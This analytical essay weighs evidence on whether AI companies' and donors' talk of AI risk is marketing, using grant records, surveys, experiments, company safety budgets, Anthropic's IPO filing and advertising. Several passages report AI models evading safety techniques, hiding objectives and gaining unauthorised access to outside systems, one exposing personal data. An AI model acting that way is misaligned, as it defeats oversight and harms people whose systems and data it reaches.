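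A costly gift is weaker evidence of a donor's motives when the donor is a billionaire. Losing half of a very large fortune changes little about how a person lives, so a donor may give up money for influence, reputation or a place in history as readily as for safety. Moskovitz and Tuna have also already given up any personal profit from Anthropic's success. That answers the crudest form of the charge, but it also means they would lose nothing themselves if the company had to slow down.

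Their grantees might lose a lot of funding. TNW points out that as AI fortunes replace older ones, the budget for independent scrutiny of AI will rise and fall with the value of the companies being examined. A law that slowed the leading laboratories would lower their share prices, and the groups that had campaigned for it could see their grants shrink just when someone needed to check that the companies were complying.

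## Money and attention for present harms: the distraction version tested

Funders of AI risk work gave about $566 million in 2025 and expected to give more than three times as much in 2026. If the distraction version of the marketing claim is right, some of that growth came at the expense of work on present harms such as discrimination. That would mean AI risk talk caused money or attention for present harms to fall, or to grow less than it otherwise would have. A fall would show up in grant records. Slower growth is harder to detect because it requires comparing those records with what would have happened if nobody had warned of extinction.

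### Grants for work on present harms

Two large American foundations, Ford and MacArthur, funded work on AI's present harms before ChatGPT existed. Both have funded three small groups: AI for the People, the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and the Algorithmic Justice League, which studies bias in AI systems. The foundations awarded these groups $3.07 million in 2021 and $3.28 million in 2023.

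That 7% increase was smaller than inflation, but Ford's later grants covered shorter periods. Ford gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021, or $114,000 a year, and $1.33 million over three years in 2023, or about $443,000 a year. It made the second grant three months after the extinction statement. Foundations can take months to approve a grant, so Ford may have decided on it before the statement appeared.

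Much larger pledges followed. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, without giving a timetable. In 2025, ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla and the Omidyar Network, formed a coalition called Humanity AI and promised $500 million over five years, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. The announcement does not list each foundation's share.

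| When | Funder | Sum | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 and 2020 | Ford, to the Algorithmic Justice League | $0.41 million | Granted |
| 2021 | Ford and MacArthur, to the three groups | $3.07 million | Granted |
| 2023 | Ford and MacArthur, to the same groups | $3.28 million | Granted |
| November 2023 | Ten American philanthropies | over $200 million | Pledged, no period given |
| 2025 | Humanity AI's ten members | $500 million | Pledged over five years |
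| May 2026 | Humanity AI's shared fund | $8 million | Granted |
| September 2026 | Humanity AI's shared fund | $10 million | Open to applications |

Adding the rows together could count the same money twice, because later grants may come out of earlier pledges. The ten members of Humanity AI also make most of their grants separately. The MacArthur Foundation, for instance, listed eight of its own grants in *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People*.

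### What counts as work on present harms

The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* reports that Humanity AI's members must fund at least one of five areas: democracy, education, the arts, work and personal security. Some of the resulting grants have little to do with harm. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists ten groups that received $500,000 each from the shared fund. Five clearly work on present harms: DAIR, the AI Now Institute, the Center for Democracy and Technology, the Center on Resilience & Digital Justice, and TechEquity. The others include the Council on Foreign Relations and Kinfolk Tech, which uses art and technology to change how people remember. Another $3 million went to a project that will bring communities together in libraries to discuss AI.

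On this narrow count, work on present harms received $2.5 million of the $8 million, or 31%. Adding the Pulitzer Center, which trains journalists to report on AI, would raise the share to 38%. MacArthur's own grants are just as mixed. MacArthur funded AI Now for work on national security and gave the London School of Economics $2 million for a forum on AI and social science. The shared fund's open call covers education, work and the arts, and Humanity AI (2026) invited proposals to build AI as well as to challenge it.

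The $500 million averages $100 million a year. If 31% of that went to present harms in the narrow sense, they would get about

31% × $100 million = $31 million a year.

Even the full $100 million is less than a fifth of what risk funders gave in 2025.

The OpenAI Foundation's grants show how much a loose definition of work on present harms could change the totals. Its People-First AI Fund gave $50 million to 163 community nonprofits in 2026, after a first round of the same size in 2025. According to the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026), the recipients are exploring how AI can help people use essential services and support the arts and local news. Counting the 2026 grants as work on present harms would add the equivalent of half of Humanity AI's yearly average, but most of the money pays for trying out AI.

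### How displacement could hide behind growth

Pledges to address present harms and funding for AI risk both grew, which rules out the simplest form of the distraction version, where one budget rises as the other falls. But work on present harms may still have received less money than it would have without AI risk talk, and grant records can't show whether it did. As a hypothetical example, suppose money for present harms rose from $40 million to $100 million a year. If it would have reached $130 million without the talk, the talk cost the field $30 million a year. If it would have reached only $70 million, the talk brought in an extra $30 million a year.

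The donors' identities are slight evidence against the claim that AI risk work takes money from present harms. None of Humanity AI's ten members is among the main funders of AI risk work. The OpenAI Foundation is the only large funder with money in anything like both fields, and it entered both within about a year, so it did not abandon one for the other. If Coefficient Giving, the largest risk funder, had never worried about AI, its money would more likely have gone to malaria nets than to research on biased hiring software, so its AI grants probably displaced its own other causes, if they displaced anything.

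Alarm about AI may even have attracted money to present harms. MacArthur's president, John Palfrey, explained the coalition by saying that "the stakes are too high to defer decisions to a handful of companies". Warnings from those companies' chief executives could have contributed to that feeling, but so could ChatGPT, job losses or data centres, and the announcement doesn't show how much each contributed.

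Grants could also affect what researchers choose to study, since a graduate who might have worked on discrimination can now find well-paid work on controlling advanced AI. There is little sign that this has changed what most AI researchers worry about. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports a survey that asked researchers to describe their concerns in their own words. Existential risk was not among the ten most common concerns, and only 3% named it as their greatest.

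### Searches, followers and bills in 2023

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the distraction argument step by step and concluded that its claims are largely unsupported. Their evidence that attention to present harms had not fallen came mainly from a late 2023 analysis, which covered new policies, Google searches, Twitter followers, grants and a comparison with environmentalism. Both Uuk, who works at the Future of Life Institute, and the analysis's author, who worked in AI governance, were closer to the risk-focused side.

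The search data are the most detailed. The analysis used Google searches from January 2022 onwards to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in 14 other topics, controlling for interest in AI generally. For ten of them, the effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Interest in existential risk was associated with more searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and for Emily Bender, a linguist who criticises AI hype, and with fewer for "copyright" and "AI ethics".

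The individual results are less reassuring than the average, because both increases were for critics of the industry and both decreases were for subjects. Journalists covering the extinction statement wanted someone to argue against it, so a critic could become better known without readers learning more about bias or stolen data. Bender and Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, gained Twitter followers faster in the spring of 2023, but this too could have happened without people learning more about those subjects.

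The copyright figures also show how growth and displacement can go together. Searches for the term rose by 1.3 standard deviations after the spring's warnings, but by the model's estimate they would have risen further without interest in existential risk. That estimate assumes that nothing apart from general interest in AI affected both kinds of search, and a lawsuit or a new product could easily have done so. The author acknowledged that such factors probably existed and called the evidence weak. The data also end in 2023, before most of the growth in risk funding.

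### Experiments on readers

An experiment can avoid that problem because the researchers decide who reads what. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 British. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose them to fit the results.

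Depending on their group, participants saw five news headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the groups would differ in subject but not tone. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

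As intended, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the February experiment and by 0.25 in the June one. To test for distraction, Hoes and Gilardi measured how the same headlines changed ratings of immediate harms. The table gives the change compared with people who saw no headlines. The adjusted p-value in brackets is the probability of a result at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested.

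| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | June 2024 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (below 0.01), February | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (0.37), May | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 (0.051), May | +0.11 (0.67) |

Five of the six changes are increases, whereas distraction would produce decreases. The exception, a fall of 0.42 points in perceived impact, narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level and did not recur in June, when the sample was larger. Based on the unadjusted p-value, the June result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4.

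The two results differ by more than chance would usually produce, and the experiments differed in design. In May, each participant rated one statement of each kind, and half the sample was British. In June, everyone was American and rated all the statements. Perhaps reading a list of immediate harms reminded the June participants that these mattered too. If so, the May design is closer to ordinary life, where people aren't given such a list. Even in May, the effect was less than half a point on a ten-point scale.

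The experiments measured reactions to five headlines, read once, so they can't show what years of coverage do or whether editors who run a story about extinction drop one about benefits fraud software. Hoes drew a limited conclusion in a University of Zurich announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

### What people say they fear

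Despite the warnings, the public finds present harms more compelling. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, said early in 2026 that people in its research ranked existential risk lowest among their AI concerns. Seismic's most direct evidence is a test of which messages would persuade people to act, such as by signing a petition.

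*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans that tested 18 short messages on six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and least compelling of four messages. Jobs came first on average, children's safety also did well, and existential risk came last.

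This method only ranks themes, so one had to come last even if every message alarmed people. When pollsters ask about each worry separately, the gap nearly disappears. In Seismic's survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, 60% worried about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues say that in various polls around 60% of people are concerned about losing control of AI. People seem to worry about all three but to be readier to act on the two that could affect their own families.

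Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the extinction statement and the Bletchley Park summit, then rose in August 2025 when newspapers reported suicides linked to chatbots. Publicity about one present harm raised public interest in regulation more than two years of warnings about extinction had. Seismic therefore advises people who fear extinction to talk about jobs and children. If they followed this advice, they would draw attention to present harms, even if extinction remained their main concern.

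Fear of extinction has since grown, at least among some Americans. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported in September 2026 that 61% of liberals were concerned about AI ending humanity, up from 42% in 2023. Among conservatives, the share barely changed, from 45% to 44%. In the same month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* found that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

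Worry about present and near-term harms didn't fall in response to talk of AI risk. In a 2026 Gallup poll, 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and concern about job losses had risen. Americans were more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of climate change, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026).

The two kinds of worry also tend to occur in the same people. *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)* asked Americans how far they agreed with statements about AI, on a scale from −3 to +3. Agreement averaged 1.4 for concern about bias and privacy, and 1.2 for the view that AI poses significant danger. People who agreed with one were more likely to agree with the other. If each person had a fixed amount of worry to divide, those more worried about one would probably be less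 worried about the other. But some people are more anxious than others, which could mask a small trade-off within each person.

### Legislators with limited time

A survey respondent can rate one problem nine out of ten without lowering the rating of another, but a legislature has limited hearings, staff and votes. Suppose a committee holds ten hearings a year, two of them on AI and both about present harms. Warnings of catastrophe might lead it to hold five on AI, three of them about catastrophe, and present harms would still get two. Or it might hold three on AI, two of them about catastrophe, and present harms would get only one, even though AI got more time overall. Experiments on ordinary readers can't show which outcome is more common.

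The critics' best example is the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that the issue had by then reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament. Three of the summit's four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth had to cover all of democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness and equality. The organisers chose this focus deliberately, saying that existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with harms such as bias and misinformation.

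Swoboda and colleagues defend the choice by comparing it to environmental policy, where international summits concentrate on global warming and leave habitat loss to others. This defense is fair if others do take up the remaining problems, as happened in the United States, where President Biden's executive order on AI, issued days before the summit, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Swoboda and colleagues add that in 2024 California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic risk. If warnings of catastrophe had dominated his agenda, he would more likely have done the reverse.

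British legislators also took a different line from the summit. A House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. It listed cyberattacks, child abuse material and disinformation among the near-term risks, though it did not rule out catastrophe. The warning shows that the critics' argument had reached Parliament, but it also suggests that the committee saw some danger of distraction.

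Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI & Digital Policy, a nonprofit concerned with fairness and accountability, sees polarisation as another way present harms could lose out. She told the Inquirer that money flowing into the opposing AI camps had polarised the field, so that policymakers now either embrace AI safety or, like the Trump administration, push back against it. She thinks this undermines policy just when AI's effects on civil rights need more attention. If she is right, a bill on biased hiring software could fail even when legislators have time to consider it, because they associate all AI regulation with one side of a fight about extinction.

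Some groups are trying to combine the two agendas. The Pro-Human AI Coalition, which has more than 50 member organisations, campaigns on both safety and who controls people's data. Its founders include Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute and Frank McCourt of Project Liberty. An alliance makes it harder for legislators to treat the causes as rivals, but it doesn't oblige them to act on both.

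A federal override of state AI laws would be a stronger test of the distraction claim than any summit. Congress has not passed one, but if it cancelled all state AI laws in exchange for rules on catastrophic AI risks, such as those Senate negotiators were drafting in the autumn of 2026, people would lose legal protection against present harms as a direct result.

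## Company budgets: safety research, product development and advertising

Company budgets are mainly relevant to the sales version of the marketing claim, which holds that talking about AI's dangers helps sell it. If that is true, companies should pay to mention the dangers in their advertising. If they don't mean what they say about the dangers, they should spend almost nothing on reducing them. The first prediction is easy to check because advertisements are public, and the ads give it little support. The second is harder to check because AI companies disclose only parts of their safety spending, and the figures measure different things.

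### What the companies have disclosed

| Disclosure | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pledge, July 2023 | 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years | A promise to one research team |
| Frontier Model Forum's safety fund, October 2023 | Just over $10 million | A shared fund for outside researchers |
| UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project | Over £27 million | Money pooled by companies, donors and others |
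| Anthropic's estimate for 13 to 20 July 2026 | About 6% of the computing power used for AI research and development | Safety work inside the company in one week |
| OpenAI's statement of August 2026 | About 20% extra computing | The cost of monitoring, not of research |

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, and promised it a fifth of the company's existing computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team within a year. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything near the promised share and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Jan Leike, who co-led the team and later moved to Anthropic, said when he resigned that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

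The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If a company's computing power grows tenfold, 20% of the original amount is 2% of the new total. OpenAI got favourable coverage for the promise and apparently kept most of the chips for other uses, which is good evidence that it put few resources behind its talk of AI risk in 2023 and 2024.

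The companies' contributions to shared funds are tiny compared with their spending. Manifund notes that nobody has published how much each backer gave to the British project. But *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic alone had operating expenses of $17.5 billion from July to September 2026, or about $7.9 million an hour. At that rate, Anthropic spent as much as the Forum's whole fund in about 76 minutes and as much as the British fund in under five hours.

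AI companies do most of their safety research internally, so Anthropic's estimate that safety work used 6% of its AI research compute is more informative. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that the company made the estimate in September and also put research driven by AI itself at about 12% of the same total. The estimate covers only one company and one week. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic said it planned to have outside evaluators monitor such figures and expected them to shift if the industry agreed to slow down together.

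Whether 6% is a lot depends on the comparison. Suppose Anthropic spent $4 billion on computing for research in the third quarter. (The sum is invented, but it is well within the company's expenses.) Safety work would then have used

6% × $4 billion = $240 million

in three months, when the main funders of AI risk work gave about $566 million between them in the whole of 2025. The same $240 million would be 1.4% of Anthropic's operating expenses for the quarter.

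Computing power is also a poor measure of effort. Researchers studying how models reason can often use small ones, while training a leading model takes enormous numbers of chips, so safety's share of staff could be well above its share of computing. Public staff numbers are scarce and old. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that the OpenAI group working on the safety of very advanced AI had shrunk from about 30 people to about 16. Published papers are another possible measure. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory estimated in 2024 that about 2% of AI research concerned safety, but this figure covers the whole field, and companies do not publish all their research.

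### Anthropic's accounts

A company that sells shares to the American public must publish a prospectus that sets out its accounts and the main risks to its business. Anthropic made its prospectus public on 26 October 2026. OpenAI had filed confidentially months earlier. In *AI*, a newsletter post on Anthropic's filing, Parekh (2026) expected OpenAI's listing to follow in 2027.

Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*). An amended prospectus a week later added the third quarter, when revenue reached $17.0 billion and a $974 million operating profit turned into a $567 million loss. Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term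 compute*). It had also signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, to be paid over roughly two decades.

None of these figures separates out safety spending. American accounting rules require companies to report their research and development spending, but not how much of it went to making products less dangerous. The Straits Times (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, reported that a draft of the document, which Reuters reviewed in September, didn't disclose that amount either. The larger companies Alphabet and Meta put about $91 billion and $72 billion into capital projects in 2025, but their accounts have no line for AI safety research.

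One unusual item is a $2.0 billion third-quarter charge for matching employees' donations to charity. The charge used no cash, and the charities could work on any cause. But it exceeded the $1.85 billion that all the main funders expected to give to AI risk work in 2026, and it was large enough on its own to turn a profit into a loss. A company trying to look as profitable as possible before a share sale would have had a reason to avoid the charge, although the matching programme may also have helped it recruit and keep staff.

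### Why nobody agrees on what counts as safety spending

A company could honestly count work on reinforcement learning from human feedback as either safety research or product development. The technique began partly as safety research. People rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce more of the kind people prefer. This training makes models less likely to give dangerous instructions, and it also helped turn an erratic text generator into ChatGPT, one of the fastest-selling products in history.

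The definition of safety research can make a company's safety share several times larger or smaller. Suppose a company uses 5% of its research computing to study whether models deceive their developers, 15% to make models follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and 80% to make models more capable. Its safety share is 5% if only the first kind of work counts and 20% if the second does too.

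Some companies use "safety" to mean something other than AI safety. Mark Zuckerberg told US senators in January 2024 that Meta had spent more than $20 billion on "safety and security" since 2016. He meant mostly the policing of its social networks, such as removing scams and child abuse material. By that definition, Meta would be the industry's largest funder of safety, even though Zuckerberg has long played down fears of an AI takeover.

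Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, considered what to exempt from a limit on the computing that companies use to make AI more capable. They assumed that companies would relabel their work to escape the limit, so they preferred to count some harmless work as capability research than to let capability research pass as safety. They also concluded that the boundary is too fuzzy for a perfect measure. Under such a strict rule, a company's safety share would probably be lower than the company's own figure.

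*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how much computing goes to AI research, safety research and serving customers, with outside auditors checking the reports. This would make a figure like Anthropic's 6% much more useful, because other companies would have to publish theirs and none could choose a favorable week to report. Auditors could confirm that a company had applied its definition of safety research honestly, but someone else would still have to choose the definition.

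### Costs that don't depend on a label

A company that stops training a model, or decides not to sell one, gives something up, however it describes the decision. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training in August 2026 and added safety monitoring. If the overhead means 20 extra units of computing for every 100 units of monitored work, monitoring takes 20 ÷ 120, or about 17%, of the total, which is a serious loss of capacity for a company short of chips.

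OpenAI's spending on monitoring is evidence that it feared losing control of its models, though not necessarily that it feared extinction. OpenAI's agents had already broken into another company's systems, and a repeat could bring lawsuits and frighten customers. An executive who thought talk of human extinction was nonsense might have paid for the same monitoring.

Anthropic, whose warnings are louder, saw no need to pause. In September it released a new version of its Opus model, ten days after Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower development at the frontier. Anthropic told investors that "continuous and overlapping" releases were part of staying at that frontier and that new models drove its revenue. Mowshowitz (2026), who takes extinction risk seriously, concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company would not slow down on its own. In his summary, Anthropic's core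 plan is to use its models to build better models, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

Critics can fairly say that Anthropic's warnings have not cost it many sales. Its defenders can answer that a pause by one company would mostly help the others, which is why Amodei asked for the whole industry to slow down. Whichever side is right, Anthropic would be expected to keep releasing models while there was no industry-wide agreement to slow down, so its release schedule is little help in deciding between them. Its behaviour under such an agreement would be much better evidence.

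### How the prospectus treats catastrophe

On its cover, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) presents the company's legal structure as consistent with a commitment to AI safety and describes a trust with the power to elect most of the board. Later, in the risk factors, Anthropic warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company shared the concern, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

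Some of the details are unattractive to investors. Anthropic said that its models had become better at evading some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment might decline. It warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. According to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), the company also disclosed that four models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case the model obtained administrator access and viewed an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

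The risk section of Anthropic's prospectus attracted nearly as much attention for its length as for its contents. It fills about 94 of the document's roughly 300 pages and contains 69,800 words, more than four times as many as Meta used in its prospectus. But Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, used 50,400 words in its filing, so a long risk section doesn't necessarily reflect a threat to humanity. Much of Anthropic's section covers ordinary matters such as computing contracts and competition, along with the company's dispute with the Pentagon.

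Securities law also makes the prospectus weaker evidence for either side. A company that leaves out a serious risk can be sued if the risk comes true, so its lawyers will include extinction if executives have said publicly that it could happen. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. After that, Anthropic could hardly have left the risk out, whether he believed the number or had made it up to impress people.

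The wording of the filing's warning is more informative than its presence, because Anthropic had some choice about the wording. If fear attracts investors, Anthropic should have emphasized the danger, but Mowshowitz found that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly, in the passive voice, and treats most problems with controlling AI as routine. He thought Anthropic was playing the danger down "quite a lot", and that it wanted credit for a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company.

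One passage does work as both a warning and a sales pitch. In the November amendment, Anthropic said it might "imminently" reach a threshold in its safety policy at which AI dramatically accelerates progress in AI. Reaching it would bring extra safety duties and, by Anthropic's account, a more dangerous period. An investor could also read the passage as a forecast that the company's products are about to improve very quickly. The claim that risk talk is marketing is most plausible here, because the warning is good news to a shareholder even if the danger isn't exaggerated.

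Anthropic's direct pitch to investors was about safety rather than danger. It said that reliable, trustworthy and secure AI was a collective responsibility and "that the market will reward it", although it also said the returns on its safety investments were unclear. This suggests a subtler version of the marketing claim, in which Anthropic could gain from fear of AI in general if customers see it as the careful supplier. If that version is right, its commercials should promote its caution.

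### What the commercials said

Several AI companies bought advertising slots during the February 2026 Super Bowl, the final of the American football season. These slots are the most expensive on US television, at about $8 million for 30 seconds. OpenAI's ad promoted its coding tool, Codex, with the message that anyone can build things. Google's showed a mother and her son using Gemini to picture their new home. Neither ad suggested that the technology might be dangerous.

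Anthropic's campaign was more hostile. It showed people asking a chatbot for personal advice, and the chatbot suddenly advertising a product to them. The target was OpenAI, which was about to introduce advertising in ChatGPT, and Altman called the campaign dishonest. So Anthropic was willing to sell with fear, but it used the fear of a rival's chatbot exploiting a private conversation, which is a present or very near harm. The campaign didn't mention catastrophe, even though it had a huge audience and Anthropic is known for warning about catastrophic risks.

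Amazon's commercial for its assistant Alexa+ came closest to the theme of AI risk. In it, the actor Chris Hemsworth imagines the assistant killing him in a series of household accidents, and the commercial makes fun of him for worrying. Amazon evidently saw fear of AI as an obstacle to sales that humor might remove.

Campaigns outside the Super Bowl were even gentler. In autumn 2025, OpenAI showed people using ChatGPT to cook a meal or plan a trip, and Anthropic presented Claude as a partner for people with hard problems, under the slogan "Keep thinking". Because these companies pay to find out what persuades customers, their choices are clear evidence against the idea that talk of danger helps sell AI to the public. The campaigns are much weaker evidence against the idea that such talk impresses banks, defence ministries or investors, since companies mostly reach them through meetings and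 the press.

### Mythos and free publicity

A company doesn't need to buy advertising if reporters will write about it for free. Critics made this point about Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos, which drew worldwide coverage that doesn't appear in an advertising budget. So even though paid commercials don't mention AI's dangers, talk of those dangers could still be marketing.

Mythos does seem to have helped Anthropic's business. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* attributed the company's growth to demand for its coding tools and, more recently, to the capabilities of Mythos, which it said had found more than 10,000 previously unknown vulnerabilities across major operating systems. Buyers of security software would have wanted a tool with that record even if Anthropic had sold it to everyone from the first day and never mentioned danger.

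Most publicity comes in the first days after an announcement, so a company that wanted only publicity could lift its restrictions soon afterwards, while one that feared misuse would keep them until the vulnerabilities were fixed. Outsiders cannot see how much Anthropic gave up in sales while its restrictions were in place.

Revenue is also weak evidence on whether AI risk talk is marketing. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 144% in the second quarter of 2026, when it announced Mythos, and by 47% in the third. In dollars, the increase fell from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. This is consistent with a boost from Mythos, but demand for coding tools was rising throughout, and price cuts and discounts reduced third-quarter growth by about $600 million. Anthropic's executives gave some of their starkest warnings in September, too late to have much effect on third-quarter sales.

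### Do warnings raise sales or share prices?

Of these messages, advertising unrelated to catastrophe drew the clearest response. Claude's daily users rose 11% after the Super Bowl, according to an analysis by the bank BNP Paribas reported by CNBC. At the end of February, Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store, just after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

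Consumers may have been rewarding a principle, or they may have just noticed a product in the news. Anthropic's stand concerned particular uses of AI by a government, and the company warned in its prospectus that the dispute could damage its reputation and lead customers to delay or abandon purchases. The episode is stronger evidence that caution can attract customers than that talk of danger can.

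Anthropic's share sale is among the weakest evidence that AI risk talk is marketing, though it is the most tempting. On 19 November 2026 the company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price. The warnings evidently did not deter investors, but Anthropic's quarterly revenue had grown more than twelvefold in a year, and investors would probably have wanted the shares without those warnings.

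To measure the effect of the warnings, a researcher would need to know what investors would have paid without them. When a company's shares already trade, comparing the price just before and just after an unexpected statement gives a rough answer. Anthropic's shares were not yet on the market, and its leaders had been warning of catastrophe for years, so the prospectus contained little news on that subject. News about growth seems to have mattered. Mowshowitz estimated from prediction markets, where people bet on future events, that Anthropic's expected value fell by about 4% on the news that its growth had slowed.

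An experiment could provide better evidence. Researchers could show corporate technology buyers two announcements of the same model with the same test results, one with an added warning that the model might be dangerous, and ask what they would pay for access. If the warning raised the price, that would directly support the sales version of the claim. The warning might just as easily lower the price, since the buyers' lawyers would also read it.

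## What spending records cannot settle

Even a complete set of filings would not settle why the payments were made. Someone who fears AI and someone who hopes to profit from its regulation could give the same amount to the same group, and one person could have both motives. The filings would also omit speech that costs nothing, and a payment's size would not show whether it changed anything.

### Baptists and bootleggers

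In 1976 the economist Bruce Yandle began reviewing proposed regulations for the US government, expecting to teach the regulators economics. He found that many already knew it. He also found that industry representatives sometimes feared he would succeed in removing costly rules.

Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains this with the laws that closed bars on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because the laws shut down legal competitors for a day. The two groups did not have to cooperate, and the Baptists could be sincere.

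Yandle argues in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) that lasting social regulation needs both kinds of supporter. Baptists give politicians a public reason to act, and bootleggers put some of their expected profits into politics. Yandle thought the details of a rule showed whether bootleggers were involved. Bootleggers would not support a ban on Sunday drinking, for example, because they wanted less competition, not less drinking.

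Yandle's best example is the Clean Air Act of 1977, which required expensive scrubbers at all new coal-fired power stations, even those that burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did eastern producers of high-sulphur coal, because power stations now had less reason to switch to cleaner western coal. Yandle considers stricter rules for new plants than for existing ones a typical sign of bootleggers. State AI safety laws mostly lack this sign because they cover the largest developers, whether established or new. A federal testing rule could have it if testers were slow to approve newcomers.

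The theory applies equally to opponents of regulation. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a review by another regulatory economist, found the pattern everywhere but concluded that the winning moral arguments vary greatly between administrations. Companies that want to override state AI laws have a commercial interest in doing so. Their public argument is about American leadership, and some people who make it surely believe it. NOTUS (2026) reported that Leading the Future, the super PAC that favours light regulation, said lawmakers must not be distracted by "demagoguery" that would make the country fall behind.

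The theory also fits AI less neatly because Yandle described two distinct groups, while at Anthropic the same people can belong to both. Dario Amodei was reviewing grant applications for AI safety research in 2015, six years before Anthropic existed, and he now owns part of the company, which might gain from safety laws.

### When belief and profit point the same way

If a donor's beliefs and financial interest could each explain a gift, the record of the gift cannot show which one motivated it. Gifts are informative when one motive disappears or the two conflict.

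Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna gave up any personal profit from their Anthropic shares in early 2025, yet Coefficient Giving roughly doubled its AI grants that year. Their giving therefore doesn't seem to have depended on personal profit, although it could have influenced their earlier decisions.

Some gifts to the Public First network are also hard to explain by profit. Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026), a page in a tracker of election filings, lists $50,000 from an employee of Meta's superintelligence laboratory. Citation Needed lists $250,000 from Google DeepMind staff. If the network exists to help Anthropic against its rivals, these donors funded an effort against their own employers. They may own shares in Anthropic or hope to work there, but a simpler explanation is that they agree with the cause. Their gifts are evidence only of their own motives, not of why Anthropic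 gave the network's parent group $40 million.

### Speech that costs nothing

Executives' speeches and interviews don't count as lobbying, and most cost nothing, so they leave no financial record at all.

A critic could use advertising rates to put a price on executives' warnings about AI risk. Suppose 200 television programmes each show one minute of an executive's warning, and a minute of advertising on each would cost $50,000. The critic would then value the coverage at $10 million.

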